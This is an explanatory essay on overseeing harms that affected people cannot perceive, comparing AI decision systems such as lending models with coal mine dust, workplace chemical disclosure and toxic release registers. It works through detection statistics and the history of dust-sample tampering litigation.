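# Oversight when the people harmed cannot observe the system that harms them

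## Why some harms cannot be seen by the people they fall on

People cannot see some of the hazards they are exposed to, such as coal dust, solvents in drinking water and radiation. Public health has developed laws and methods of measurement to deal with these. Artificial intelligence (AI) now raises the same difficulty. Software helps to sort loan applications, job applications, insurance claims and hospital patients, and the people being sorted often never use it themselves. Oversight of any hazard depends on somebody noticing the damage. When the people harmed cannot notice it, somebody else has to measure it, and oversight then depends heavily on who does the measuring and who pays for it.

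A hidden harm is one that a person cannot notice, or cannot trace to its source, from what they can see. A woman may have suffered one if a scoring program rated her loan application and the bank sent her a refusal. A coal miner may have suffered one if, after twenty years underground, he starts to lose his breath on the stairs in his fifties.

The miner and the loan applicant are both affected persons, people harmed by a system whether or not they use it or know of it. The mining company and the bank are operators, the organisations that run the hazardous process or the AI system and control the records about it. Nobody can weigh the dust in a living miner's lungs or observe directly whether an applicant will repay, so operators and regulators use a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the one they care about. Examples are the weight of dust on an air filter and a credit score.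 A monitor is an instrument, inspector or auditor that records what a system does, and it may work for anyone, including the operator. A representative is a person or body that acts for affected people, whether or not they chose it. Miners choose their union, for example, but loan applicants don't choose the agency that supervises their bank.

### Four things a person may not know

An affected person may not know that a system exists, or may know that such systems exist but not that one was applied to her. Even if she knows it was applied to her, she may not know that it left her worse off. Or she may know that she is worse off but not that the system was the cause.

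In *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes*, Felstiner, Abel and Sarat (1980) coined the phrase "unperceived injurious experience" for an injury that the victim has not recognised. They divided the process leading to a lawsuit into naming (seeing that one has been injured), blaming (holding somebody responsible) and claiming (asking that person for a remedy), and they held that most injuries drop out early and never come to light. For example, shipyard workers who installed insulation used to assume they would have trouble breathing after ten years, and asbestosis became a disease one could claim for only when they stopped taking this for granted. Felstiner and colleagues concluded that cheaper courts and free lawyers help people who already know that somebody wronged them, and may put everyone else at a greater disadvantage.

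People affected by automated decisions may not know that such systems exist, let alone recognise that one has harmed them. In a survey of 3,513 UK residents, described by the Ada Lovelace Institute in *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* (2025), 93% had heard of driverless cars and 90% of facial recognition in policing. Only 24% had heard of AI that helps decide who is eligible for a loan, and 18% of AI in welfare assessments, according to NatCen's *How does public feel about artificial intelligence AI*.

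People can know that a kind of system exists without knowing that they have encountered it. *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* (Parikh, McCormick and colleagues, 2026) borrows a distinction from air pollution research between personal and ambient exposure. Personal exposure to AI is the use a person chooses, such as asking a chatbot about a symptom. Ambient exposure is what institutions and platforms do with AI whatever the person chooses. Someone who has never opened a chatbot may still have an AI system adjudicate an insurance claim or set their waiting time in an emergency department. Sometimes nothing happens that would prompt a person to ask about the system. *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting* (2025) points out that if an advertising network shows an offer only to certain people, the others are probably unaware that it excluded them, and a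 legal right to ask for the logic of an automated decision is of little help to somebody who does not know of the decision. Even people who know they are exposed may not know how much, just as a miner may know that he breathes dust but not the amount, which is what matters for his lungs.

People can miss a harm because it appears late or because each instance is too small to notice. Cecot (2020), in *The Data Gap*, gives average latency periods of 25 years for arsenic and 18 for asbestos, and by then the company responsible may be insolvent or gone. Lu (2024), in *Regulating Algorithmic Harms*, argues that AI harms often take "small and invisible forms" and so add up while regulators miss them. The loan applicant, by contrast, knows she did not get the loan but cannot tell whether an even-handed lender would have given it to her.

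Even people who notice a harm may be unable to tell what caused it. Smoking can also cause breathlessness, and a bank may refuse a loan because of old debts. An honest doctor or bank clerk looking at a single case may be unable to identify the cause either. Asking people about their symptoms is also unreliable, because the questions change what people notice. Felstiner and colleagues saw this problem and reasoned from totals instead. Suppose that 30% of a population exposed to a given level of radiation will develop cancer, and that only 10% know they are ill. Then about a fifth of that population is ill and unaware, though nobody can yet say who.

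### One refusal, and three thousand

The same reasoning applies to the loan. Suppose a biased lender approves 60% of applicants from one group and 55% of equally qualified applicants from a second group, while a fair lender approves 60% of both. Before applying to a lender, a woman from the second group thinks there is a 10% chance that it is biased. It refuses her. How much should her suspicion grow?

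A biased lender refuses 45% of people like her and a fair one refuses 40%, so her refusal is only 0.45/0.40 = 1.125 times as likely if the lender is biased. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, multiplies her prior odds by that ratio:

odds of bias after the refusal = (0.10 / 0.90) × (0.45 / 0.40) = 0.125

probability of bias = 0.125 / 1.125 ≈ 11%

Her suspicion of bias has risen from 10% to about 11%. If she kept applying to this lender and each decision were independent, she would need nineteen refusals in a row before she could reasonably think bias more likely than not.

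Now give somebody the lender's records. The number of applicants that an analyst needs from each group, in order to detect a difference between two approval rates p₁ and p₂, is approximately

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here z₁ = 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5% if the lender is fair, and z₂ = 0.84 sets the chance of detecting a real gap of this size (the test's "power") at 80%. With p₁ = 0.60 and p₂ = 0.55, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.4875 / 0.0025, or about 1,530 applicants in each group. A medium-sized lender may have that many on file. The table repeats both calculations for other gaps, with the first group's approval rate fixed at 60%.

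| Second group's approval rate | How many times as likely a refusal is under bias | What a 10% suspicion becomes after one refusal | Records needed from each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.5 | 14.3% | about 94 |
| 50% | 1.25 | 12.2% | about 385 |
| 55% | 1.125 | 11.1% | about 1,530 |
| 59% | 1.025 | 10.2% | about 37,800 |

Even when a lender's approval rates for two groups differ by twenty percentage points, a rejected applicant's own result is only weak evidence of the gap, though fewer than two hundred files would usually reveal it. A gap of one point means 10,000 fewer loans for every million applicants from the group with the lower rate, but only a very large lender, or someone with access to its files, has enough records to detect it.

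If 200 applicants from each group compared letters, they would detect the five-point gap about 17% of the time. They would also need successful applicants and members of the other group to take part, and those people have no grievance to motivate them. Whoever holds the pooled records can see what no individual can, and that is usually the operator. Masaar's *Digital Decisions, Tangible Consequences* (2026) describes a rejected job applicant in this position: she does not know whether anyone read her application or which version of the software rated it, and the organisation that designed or bought the tool keeps the evidence.

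Telling people more about their own cases does not close this gap. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) makes a good argument for disclosing the proxies and procedures behind a decision, partly because people can then challenge errors. That helps a lot if an applicant's file contains somebody else's debt. But even a complete and truthful account of one refusal would not reveal the five-point difference, which can be seen only by comparing files.

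Pooled records can show that a lender treats two groups differently without showing who lost a loan because of it. Of every 100 applicants from the second group, the biased lender refuses 45, and a fair one would have refused 40. If the bias only turned approvals into refusals, a refused applicant who knew the lender was biased could put the chance that bias caused her refusal at no more than 5 in 45, or one in nine. The same problem arises in toxic injury cases. Courts, Cecot explains, typically want proof of general causation, meaning that the substance can cause the illness, and then of specific causation, meaning that it caused this plaintiff's illness. Statistics are much better at establishing general causation.

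The example also assumes that the two groups are equally qualified, which is the hardest part to establish. With real data, somebody has to decide what "qualified" means, and that decision can make a gap appear or vanish.

Reliable epidemiological analysis is also expensive, typically costing millions of dollars by Cecot's account. Once it exists, anyone can use it, so each potential plaintiff has a reason to wait for another to pay. The company has little reason to pay either if nobody can sue without the study. Bank records are cheaper to analyse than blood because the lender has already collected them, but the incentives look much the same.

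### The argument for treating AI like a toxic hazard

Several writers have concluded from such parallels that AI oversight should learn from the regulation of poisons. Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard Law School compared AI to asbestos at a medical conference in 2019. The Berkman Klein Center's *Will artificial intelligence replace doctors?* (2019) quotes him as saying that AI is "all over the place" though nobody explicitly installed it, and that it may have latent effects that people come to regret once it is too hard to remove.

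Miranda Bogen's essay *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* (2026) compares AI systems to PFAS, synthetic compounds that spread through consumer goods and water supplies decades before public science understood them. Bogen expects some AI harms to be acute and easy to observe, but argues that others will accumulate at low doses, raising everyone's risk while harming only some people. Those people, she writes, are "nearly certain to be unidentifiable at an individual level". She contrasts a hiring tool that rejects a candidate outright, which leaves an event to examine, with one that consistently ranks certain candidates lower. The second can do as much damage over the years and is far harder to see.

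She is more interested in what happened once regulators began to look for low-dose harm. In the 1970s instruments improved until they could detect chemicals at parts per billion, and US agencies produced very different estimates of risk from the same studies because they extrapolated differently. Industry and public interest groups both sued. In 1983 a National Research Council committee responded with a report known as the Red Book, which separated risk assessment (how bad the harm is and how sure anyone is of it) from risk management (what should be done about it). It divided assessment into four steps: identifying the hazard, relating dose to response, measuring exposure and characterising the risk. The disputes continued, but people could now say which step they disagreed about.

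Bogen warns that whoever sets the default assumptions largely determines the conclusions. US radiation limits have long rested on the assumption that any dose, however small, adds a proportional risk of cancer. In May 2025 an executive order directed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to reconsider that assumption and adopt threshold limits instead. According to Bogen, no new epidemiological evidence had prompted the order. In the lending example, the 5% false-alarm rate and, above all, the definition of "equally qualified" are defaults of the same kind. A lender that chooses both has a fair amount of control over what its audit will find.

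In *The Developing Law of AI*, Kaminski (2023) uses liability law to compare AI harms with environmental harms. Courts normally want an identifiable victim who has already been injured. AI harms tend to be systemic, litigators struggle to trace their causes, and some "may not yet be vested", meaning that they are still risks of future injury. Kaminski writes that environmental harms have the same structure, including the collective action problem among the people injured. This is a reason for rules that apply in advance and to whole systems, because individual lawsuits will come late or never.

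What might such rules look like? Smuha (2021), in *Beyond the individual*, offers the most concrete answer. She names a "knowledge gap" problem (people do not notice the harm or cannot prove it) and a "threshold" problem (the harm to each person is too small to be worth a lawsuit), and observes that European environmental law long ago stopped relying on injured individuals to come forward. From it she takes three proposals:

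- Operators would carry out and publish an impact assessment before deploying a system that could damage interests the whole of society shares, and the public could comment on it. Public authorities would enforce standards afterwards.
- A public agency would gather independent information on the effects of AI, as the European Environment Agency does on the state of the environment.
- Anyone could request information about AI systems that public bodies use, take part in decisions about them and challenge unlawful ones in court, without first showing a personal injury.

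The last of these matters most for hidden harm, because it removes the requirement that an affected person cannot meet. Smuha wrote when the EU's AI Act was still a proposal. National Board of Trade Sweden's *Collective Societal Risks* finds that, even after the Act passed, EU rules still concentrate on technical risks, illegal content and individual harm, and leave out the cumulative effects of lawful systems.

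### Where the comparison gives way

Bogen concedes that AI differs from chemicals and radiation in several ways. The set of chemicals to regulate is reasonably finite and the physics of radiation does not change, whereas the number of AI models keeps growing and a minor adjustment can change how safe a model is. Limits on AI, particularly on systems that generate text and images, can also restrict free expression in a way that limits on industrial chemicals do not.

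The point about numbers is weaker than it sounds. Cecot cites more than 80,000 substances on the US inventory of industrial chemicals for which there is no reliable information on harms, so even a finite list has been too long for regulators to handle.

Change over time is a much more serious objection. A toxicology study from 1985 still applies because the compound it tested has not changed, but a lender can retrain its model next month. If the lender handles 500 applicants a month from the second group, an analyst would need just over three months of decisions by a single version of the model to find a five-point gap. If the lender updates the model every month, no version will ever produce enough decisions. The analyst can pool versions, but the result then describes an average of models that may no longer be in use. Parikh and colleagues list this instability among the properties that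 set AI apart from other exposures. They add that AI, unlike polluted air, can improve people's health as well as damage it, so more exposure need not mean more harm. They also point out that environmental and drug researchers can use reporting that governments require, while AI companies control the data anyone would need to study their products.

Free expression constrains rules about what a chatbot may write, but it has much less bearing on a rule that a bank must test its credit model or let somebody else test it. Most of the hidden harms described so far come from systems like the bank's, which sort people and publish nothing. Smuha has a different reservation, which is that damage to democracy or the rule of law is harder to measure than an oil spill. She thinks an agency could divide such interests into parts and track those, as existing indices of the rule of law do. That seems workable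 for some of these interests, but it would rely on many proxies.

Kaminski raises a further doubt, which would hold even if the comparison were perfect. Regulation of this type brings what she calls "policy baggage" from the fields where it developed. It focuses on harms that can be counted, so an agency that assesses facial recognition will work on the error rate and neglect the effect of watching everyone in public. Its practitioners also find it hard to admit ignorance. She cites nuclear regulators who treated the risk of waste escaping from a repository as zero, although they were aware that they did not know it was. The rock at the site turned out to have fractures that let water through. This type of regulation also assumes that people will use the technology and that engineers can fix its faults, so regulators tend not to ask whether it should be used at all.

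She also found, in 2023, that lawmakers had borrowed selectively. Campaigners had asked for the environmental model, with public disclosure and participation. Most of the AI rules she reviewed instead followed corporate risk management, in which a company assesses its own system and keeps much of the result to itself. Such rules leave the pooled records where they were.

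## Coal mine dust measured by the mine operators

Since 1970 American coal companies have measured the dust their own miners breathe, as the Federal Coal Mine Health and Safety Act of 1969 required. Congress passed the act because of black lung (coal workers' pneumoconiosis), an incurable scarring of the lungs caused by inhaling coal mine dust. The system is one of the longest trials of the arrangement Kaminski found in most AI rules, in which a company assesses its own process.

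### What a miner can tell about the dust

Tim Balthis, a former mine foreman who has the fatal form of black lung at 57, told reporters that working in the dust was "like a fog", according to Michigan Public's *Black lung rates in Appalachia are high as the 1970s* (2026). He could see the dust, but not how much of it was fine enough to settle deep in his lungs, or how much was silica. Silica dust comes from the rock around a coal seam and is about 20 times as toxic as coal dust. The newest federal limit on silica, which is not yet in force, is 50 micrograms per cubic metre of air. That is roughly the weight of one grain of table salt, and nobody could tell by looking whether the air held that much or twice as much.

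Symptoms give little warning either, because early black lung can have none, according to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's *Coal Workers' Pneumoconiosis–Associated Deaths* (2025), which counted 1,754 US death certificates listing the disease from 2020 to 2023. Myers, Blackley and colleagues (2026) examined the chest X-rays of 30,319 working miners in *Assessment of pneumoconiosis by dusty job type among underground coal miners*. By their latest X-ray, miners with black lung had worked a median of 28 years underground, and those with progressive massive fibrosis, its most severe form, had worked 32, so the damage began earlier. Some miners fall ill much faster, and 14 of the 195 with massive fibrosis had worked underground for less than 20 years.

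### From the miner's belt to the government's scales

By the 1980s the law required companies to keep average respirable dust at or below 2.0 milligrams per cubic metre, and to take samples to show that they had. The Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA), the federal agency that inspects mines, weighed the samples. James Broderick, an administrative law judge, described the procedure in two decisions, the Federal Mine Safety and Health Review Commission's *In re* (1993) and its *Keystone Coal Mining v. SOL (MSHA)* (1994). (The commission is an independent body that hears challenges to mine safety citations.) At Keystone's Urling No. 1 mine in Pennsylvania, around 1989, it went like this:

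1. A technician from the parent company's dust laboratory brought battery-powered pumps to the mine and gave them to miners or their foremen.
2. A miner, usually the one running the cutting machine, clipped the pump to his belt and the sampling head to his collar. He had no formal training in using it, though somebody told him to be careful and not to turn the head upside down.
3. The pump drew two litres of air a minute through a cyclone, a small chamber that separates out the larger particles. The fine dust carried on into a plastic cassette and settled on a filter.
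4. The section foreman, who also supervised coal production, checked the pump during the second hour of the shift and the last.
5. The head of the company laboratory collected the pumps by car. An assistant took out the cassettes and filled in a data card for each, the laboratory head looked into the inlets and noted how the filters appeared, and the assistant posted them to MSHA.
6. MSHA's laboratory in Pittsburgh dried the filters and weighed them, mostly by robot. The weight of dust divided by the volume of air gave the concentration.

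Government staff handled the sample only at the last step. Compliance for a given job depended on the average of five valid samples every two months, which covered 30 shifts a year.

In eight hours the pump drew just under one cubic metre of air, so a miner working right at the limit would collect less than 2 milligrams of dust. Knocking 0.3 milligrams off the filter would lower the reading by at least 0.3 milligrams per cubic metre, enough to bring many illegal readings under the limit. MSHA was unlikely to detect this, because it received about 100,000 samples a year and opened fewer than 1% of them to look for oversized particles.

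After operators tampered with dust samples, MSHA recognized in 1975 that it needed a tamper-resistant cassette, according to *Mine Safety and Health* (1993), a review by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. Between 1980 and 2002 federal courts repeatedly convicted companies and individuals of dust-sampling fraud.

### Five thousand filters with white centres

In 1983 Robert Thaxton, an industrial hygienist at MSHA's office in Mount Hope, West Virginia, tried to work out how somebody might remove dust from a filter. He blew air backwards through 25 to 50 cassettes by mouth, with a pump and with a jet. The filters lost weight, and each had a pale disc in the middle, opposite the inlet.

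In February 1989 a technician in the same office noticed a similar disc on a filter from a Peabody Coal mine. MSHA began examining filters from that mine, then from all Peabody mines, and from August from every coal mine in the country. Peabody pleaded guilty to criminal charges in January 1991 and paid a $500,000 fine. That April and June MSHA issued about 4,700 citations to some 847 mines and proposed $6.5 million in penalties. In each citation MSHA alleged that the operator had altered the weight of a sample. Thaxton alone had decided which filters to cite, without a written protocol.

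Most of the companies contested the allegations. Broderick held a single trial from December 1992 to February 1993 on the question common to all the cases, which was whether an "abnormal white center" on a filter showed that the operator had altered it on purpose.

The government's scientists tested cassettes by blowing air through them and by dropping them, and concluded that deliberate blowing was the most probable cause of the white centres. The government's statistician testified that the white centres were not spread randomly across mines, and that they declined sharply after 19 March 1990, when MSHA began rejecting samples that had them. The companies' statistician replied that the rate had been falling steadily since September 1989. The companies' scientists argued that ordinary knocks could push air back through a filter. One of them dropped a 31-pound toolbox on a sampling hose twice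 in the courtroom, and produced a white centre each time. The cassettes in question also had a shorter gap between filter and foil than later ones, which made them easier to disturb.

MSHA had further trouble because many of the samples its own inspectors had taken also had white centres. The Labor Department's inspector general investigated whether the inspectors had cheated and closed the investigation without finding misconduct, apparently because an inspector had discovered by chance that snapping the two halves of a cassette together could make a white centre.

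In his July 1993 ruling, Broderick accepted that "abnormal white center" had a coherent meaning and that Thaxton had applied the term consistently enough. He also found that the filters marked by reversed air had, on average, lost weight. But the same marks could come from blowing into the cassette or from dropping it, stepping on the hose or snapping the halves together. He therefore concluded that the government had not shown that a white centre meant deliberate alteration, or that deliberate conduct was the only reasonable explanation.

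A second trial dealt with the 75 citations at Urling. The company's technicians testified that they had carried pumps by their hoses, dropped them, and caught the hoses in car doors. Broderick found in April 1994 that this handling could have caused the marks. The full commission upheld both decisions in November 1995 and threw out the 75 citations. In its opinion, which appears in Ezel's *Keystone Coal Mining Corporation*, the commission held narrowly that a white centre does not by itself prove tampering. The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the commission in 1998.

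None of these four rulings cleared the industry. The first trial excluded evidence about what happened at any particular mine, and only one mine then had a trial of its own. Operators settled or did not contest about 1,400 of the roughly 5,000 citations, so those never became part of the litigation. Broderick also declined to treat the cases like a job discrimination suit, in which the government may support its claim with statistics, because each citation accused a particular company of tampering with a particular sample. The problem was again one of general and specific causation, since a pattern across 847 mines might suggest that somebody had cheated without showing who.

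It hardly mattered to a miner whether his foreman blew on the filter or a technician accidentally shut the hose in a car door. Either way, the sample MSHA weighed was missing dust from the air he had breathed. The companies' best defence was that their samplers lost dust by accident, and if that was true, some of their readings had been too low for years. MSHA had cited a regulation against altering samples, which Broderick read as covering only deliberate acts, so the litigation dealt mainly with intent and much less with how far the readings were wrong.

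A tamper-resistant cassette could have prevented much of the dispute. The federal Bureau of Mines paid for a design in the 1970s, but tests of the prototype in 1978 revealed problems and the government lost interest. GAO found that the agencies did not ask for more research money between 1978 and 1991, and that the industry had no incentive to improve the cassette on its own. GAO could not judge whether officials had been right to give up on the prototype, because staff had since destroyed most of the records. After the scandal, a manufacturer privately developed a tamper-resistant cassette in 1991. The Labor Department required it in 1992, seventeen years after MSHA learned that one was needed.

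### What continuous monitors changed

MSHA officials told GAO in 1993 that continuous dust monitoring was still years away. A rule MSHA issued in 2014 required underground coal mines to use continuous personal dust monitors for the dustiest jobs starting in 2016. The miner still wears a pump and a cyclone, but the filter now sits on the end of a hollow vibrating tube. The tube vibrates more slowly as dust collects on the filter, and the instrument uses the change in frequency to calculate the dust's weight during the shift.

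The miner can read the dust level on a screen and move or ask for more ventilation, instead of waiting for a laboratory result. The company sends the readings to MSHA electronically within a day, so nobody can blow dust off a filter in an office before the government weighs it. The 2014 rule also lowered the dust limit to 1.5 milligrams, extended sampling from a maximum of eight hours to the whole shift, and raised the yearly samples for the dustiest job on each section from 30 to 60.

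The mine operator still runs the sampling, and the monitor measures only the air that reaches its inlet. Somebody can cover the inlet or hang the monitor where fresh air enters the section. A foreman can give the miner wearing it a cleaner job for the day. The company can also improve ventilation only during sampling, or cut less coal. The rule requires a sampled shift to reach at least 80% of recent average production, which still allows a company to slow down by a fifth. The dust reading alone would not reveal these methods, and some of them are legal.

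A reading taken honestly can also mislead, because the monitor weighs dust without identifying it. At a reading of 1.0 milligram per cubic metre, well within the limit, each cubic metre of air holds 50 micrograms of silica if the dust is 5% silica and 200 micrograms if it is 20%. A laboratory still has to analyse a filter to find the silica share. This matters more than it did in 1969 because mining companies have mined out the biggest seams in Appalachia and now cut through much more rock to reach the thin ones that are left.

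### The X-rays

The 1969 act also led to chest X-ray screening, a second source of evidence that does not depend on the companies' samples. The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), a federal research agency, offers the X-rays to working coal miners and classifies them by an international standard.

Among underground miners in Central Appalachia (Kentucky, Virginia and West Virginia) with at least 25 years' experience, the rate of black lung fell to a low of 7% in 1999. By 2018 it was 20.6%. *Black lung in the US 1974–2025*, a research letter NIOSH published in August 2026, put it at 32.5%, a level last seen in 1978. According to Michigan Public, NIOSH said the figure came from 91 positive results among 280 miners screened over five years. That small sample gives a 95% confidence interval of about 27% to 38%, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the rise since 2018.

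Screening is voluntary, which is a bigger concern than the sample size. Breathless miners may be more eager than others to have an X-ray, or may avoid one for fear of losing their jobs, so the bias could run in either direction. The programme also leaves out people who no longer work, including those too ill to do so. Clinics that treat retired and laid-off miners have seen the same increase. Stone Mountain, a group of clinics in Virginia, diagnosed 2,400 new cases in five years. Brandon Crum, a radiologist in private practice in Kentucky, first documented the surge in severe disease among younger miners in 2016, and NIOSH then confirmed it.

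The National Mining Association, the main industry group, cites government data showing that coal mines met the silica limit in more than 90% of samples over the past decade and in 97% in 2025. Those figures use the older limit, which is about twice as high as the one MSHA adopted in 2024. Although most samples met that limit, Kentucky Public Radio and Public Health Watch counted more than 5,000 excessive silica readings since 2014.

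The association also argues, correctly, that today's X-rays reflect the dust of past decades rather than current conditions. A miner screened in 2024 after 25 years underground started work by 1999, and his X-ray cannot show whether the air was clean in 2025. But mine operators almost certainly sampled the dust throughout his career. If a third of such miners have black lung, then the limits, the measurements or both failed to protect them. For the same reason, X-rays will not confirm or refute the 97% figure until about the 2040s.

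Cheating may explain some of the gap between the readings and the X-rays, but there is better evidence for silica. Myers and colleagues found black lung in 8.4% of underground miners in Central Appalachia and 1.5% of those elsewhere, although the same federal dust limit applied to all of them. After they allowed for years worked, the disease was 3.9 times as common in Central Appalachia, and massive fibrosis 10 times as common. The region mattered more than the job. Among miners who had ever worked as general labourers in Central Appalachia, 7.0% had black lung, compared with 2.3% of miners elsewhere who had run a cutting machine, one of the dustiest jobs underground.

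Central Appalachia's thin seams and quartz-rich rock would produce this pattern even if operators took every sample honestly. Scott Laney, the NIOSH epidemiologist who led the August study, says researchers can see silica in lungs removed at autopsy or transplant. Widespread cheating confined to that region would produce a similar pattern, and the X-rays can't rule it out. Myers and colleagues had no dust measurements for individual miners, so they could not compare each man's lungs with the readings from his shifts.

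### The fight over the silica rule

NIOSH first recommended a tighter silica limit for coal mines in 1974. MSHA adopted one fifty years later, in *Lowering Miners' Exposure to Respirable Crystalline Silica* (2024). The rule sets a limit of 50 micrograms per cubic metre averaged over eight hours, with an action level of 25. MSHA noted that other industries had been under the same limit since 2016. Operators would have to take samples and correct any overexposure, and MSHA could cite them based on their own readings. MSHA expected the rule to prevent about 1,000 deaths.

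MSHA has never enforced the lower limit. The mining industry sued, and in April 2025, days before coal mines had to comply, a federal appeals court suspended the deadlines. MSHA has since confirmed in a bulletin that the older standards apply until the court's order ends. The industry says it accepts the lower limit but objects to how MSHA would enforce it. When ventilation and water sprays do not bring the dust down, it wants to give miners respirators and keep working, as other industries do. Miners' advocates answer that the mine safety law requires clean air, and many miners say respirators clog, get too hot and make it hard to hear warnings.

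The miners' union, the United Mine Workers of America, responded to the August X-ray results by demanding "immediate, uncompromised" enforcement (Coyne, 2026, *UMWA calls for 'immediate' enforcement of silica rule*). On 10 November MSHA instead proposed a replacement rule. The proposal keeps both numbers, and MSHA presents the other changes as practical, risk-based improvements to monitoring, medical surveillance and respiratory protection (gHale, 2026, *Updated Silica Dust Rule for Miners*). Industry groups welcomed it (Focal News, 2026, *MSHA Proposes Weakening Silica Dust Rule as Black Lung Cases Surge*). Groups that campaign against black lung called it an "earlier death sentence" (Hicks, 2026, *Federal mine regulators move to loosen a major black lung safety rule*).

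The most detailed criticism comes from Jordan Barab, a former deputy head of the federal agency for workplace safety outside mining. In *MSHA Silica Proposal*, Barab (2026) objects to a 21% allowance for measurement error, under which MSHA would not cite a mine until a reading passed about 60 micrograms. There is a case for some allowance, since a reading of 52 can come from air that is really at 48. But an allowance that only favours the operator prevents some false citations while leaving more real overexposures unpunished. Setting the false-alarm rate for lenders, discussed in the previous section, involved the same trade-off.

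Barab also objects that only samples taken by MSHA's inspectors could lead to a citation for exceeding the limit. Inspectors generally visit a coal mine only about four times a year. If a mine exceeds the limit on one shift in ten, and an inspector samples one ordinary shift on each visit, the chance of catching at least one bad shift in a year is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about one in three, and that assumes nobody cleans up when the inspector arrives. Someone who remembers the white centres might still welcome the change, because a company that can be fined for its own high readings has a reason to avoid getting them, and it might measure more honestly without that threat. Operators' readings could still help MSHA decide where to send its inspectors, but there would probably be fewer of them, because the proposal would also give mines more discretion over silica monitoring and drop the quarterly tests.

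## The right to know: chemical labels at work and public registers of toxic releases

Coal companies send their dust readings to a government agency, MSHA, which decides what to do about them. In the 1980s the United States also tried telling people directly about hazards they could not see. A 1983 rule entitled factory workers to know which dangerous chemicals they handled, and a 1986 law gave the public a list of the toxic chemicals that factories released. Neither measure set limits on exposure. Supporters expected people who knew about a hazard to protect themselves or press the company to reduce it.

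### Labels, data sheets and thirty-year records

A worker who pours solvent from an unmarked drum may smell it, but he can't tell from the smell whether it damages the liver. The manufacturer is much better placed to know, so the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates most workplaces outside mining, started there. OSHA's *Hazard Communication* (1983) required companies that made or imported chemicals to assess the hazards. Employers then had to inform workers through labels, training and material safety data sheets, which describe a product's ingredients, health effects and safe handling. Employers keep the sheets and must let workers read them during their shifts.

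The 1983 rule covered only manufacturing employers. OSHA's *HCS Final Regulatory text 2012* (2012) applies to all employers. According to J. J. Keller's *Hazard communication*, the standard covers any business with at least one employee and one hazardous chemical.

A full list of ingredients could reveal a manufacturer's formula, so the standard lets the manufacturer withhold an ingredient's exact name from the sheet as a trade secret. The sheet must still list the hazards and note that the name is withheld. In a medical emergency, the manufacturer must give the name to the treating doctor or nurse immediately. Otherwise, a health professional, a worker or a worker's representative must ask in writing, explain the health reason and agree to keep the answer confidential. This arrangement is reasonable for treating a chemical burn, but it is less useful to a worker who does not yet suspect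 that his cough is connected to the product.

Workers may also have the sheet but not understand it. The standard requires employers to train them but not to test what they have learned. Even a worker who understands the whole sheet learns only what the solvent can do to people, not how much of it he has breathed. Of the four steps in the Red Book, the sheet mainly helps with identifying the hazard.

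A companion rule, OSHA's *Access to employee exposure and medical records*, entitles workers, their representatives and OSHA to see an employer's exposure measurements and medical files. Employers must generally keep exposure records for at least 30 years, and medical records for the length of employment plus 30 years, according to J. J. Keller's *Record retention* (2026). Cecot's average latency for arsenic was 25 years, so a worker who fell ill after that long could still ask for the measurements, but after 35 years the employer might have thrown them away.

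Under the rule, most representatives need a worker's written authorisation to see his records, but a recognised union can see exposure records without it. The Teamsters' *Access to Employee Exposure and Medical Records* describes this right to the union's members. It lets the union compare air measurements across a whole department, much as an analyst with a lender's files can compare applicants. Workers without a union have to organise such comparisons themselves.

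The weakness is that the rule applies only to records an employer already has. It doesn't make anyone take measurements, so an employer who has never sampled the air has little to hand over.

### What the factories report

In December 1984 a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, leaked toxic gas that killed thousands of people living nearby. Congress responded in 1986 with the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act, which created the Toxics Release Inventory (TRI), a public register of chemical releases. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) was unenthusiastic about having to run the register, according to *Rethinking Environmental Disclosure*, a law review article highly critical of the results.

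A facility in a covered industry that makes or uses more than a threshold amount of a listed chemical must report each year how many pounds it released into the air, water and land. The EPA publishes the figures for each site. By the EPA's count, 19,147 manufacturing plants reported in 2023, 88% of the facilities on the register. Plants below the thresholds do not appear, so a neighbourhood with no entries may still have toxic air.

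The law does not require plants to measure what they release. EPA's *TRI Data Quality Process* explains that facilities use monitoring data if they already have it, and otherwise make "reasonable estimates". Many multiply their output by an emission factor, an average release for that type of process. Others start with the amount of chemical they bought and subtract what went into the product and what their filters caught. Small errors in this subtraction can greatly change the result. A plant that uses 10,000 pounds of solvent and believes its equipment captures 98% of it will report releasing 200 pounds, but if the equipment captures only 96%, the actual release is 400 pounds.

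ProPublica reporters discovered that Boeing had made a much bigger mistake at its factory in Portland, Oregon. The company reported releasing 164 pounds of chromium compounds into the air in 2015, 1,954 pounds in 2016 and 5,556 in 2017. The EPA assumed that about a fifth of this was hexavalent chromium, a potent carcinogen. That would make roughly 390 pounds in 2016, but Boeing told Oregon's environmental regulator that it had released 0.53 pounds that year. The figure it gave the state was right. The others were too high because Boeing had started counting all the chromate materials it bought, without subtracting what stayed on the aeroplanes or in the pollution controls.

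The false figures went uncorrected for four years. EPA staff asked Boeing about them but did not pursue the matter after the company replied that they were accurate. ProPublica then tried to contact the 200 facilities that appeared to pose the greatest cancer risk. Of the 109 that responded, 29% said they had made errors. That rate probably doesn't apply to the whole register, because the reporters picked the plants with the highest estimated risk and so were likely to find those that had overstated their releases and miss those that had understated them.

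Understatement is the greater danger to the neighbours, and there is some evidence of it. According to ProPublica, the EPA's inspector general concluded in 2006 that emission factors had significantly underestimated pollution from several industries. Companies may also revise old reports at any time. Several facilities edited their reported releases of ethylene oxide, a gas used to sterilise medical equipment, after the EPA decided it was 30 times as carcinogenic as previously thought.

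### The fall in reported releases

On the day the EPA first published the register in 1989, companies listed on it lost an average of $4.1 million in market value. Hamilton (1995) estimated this loss in *Pollution as News* using an event study, which compares each company's share price on the day of an announcement with the price that general market movements would predict. Konar and Cohen (1997), in *Information As Regulation*, found that the companies whose shares had fallen most later cut their reported emissions by more than others in their industries.

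Reported releases also fell overall. *Rethinking Environmental Disclosure* cites EPA figures showing a 44% drop after reporting began and a 58% drop between 1988 and 2005. The EPA (2025) reported a 54% drop over 25 years, while the US economy grew by 75%.

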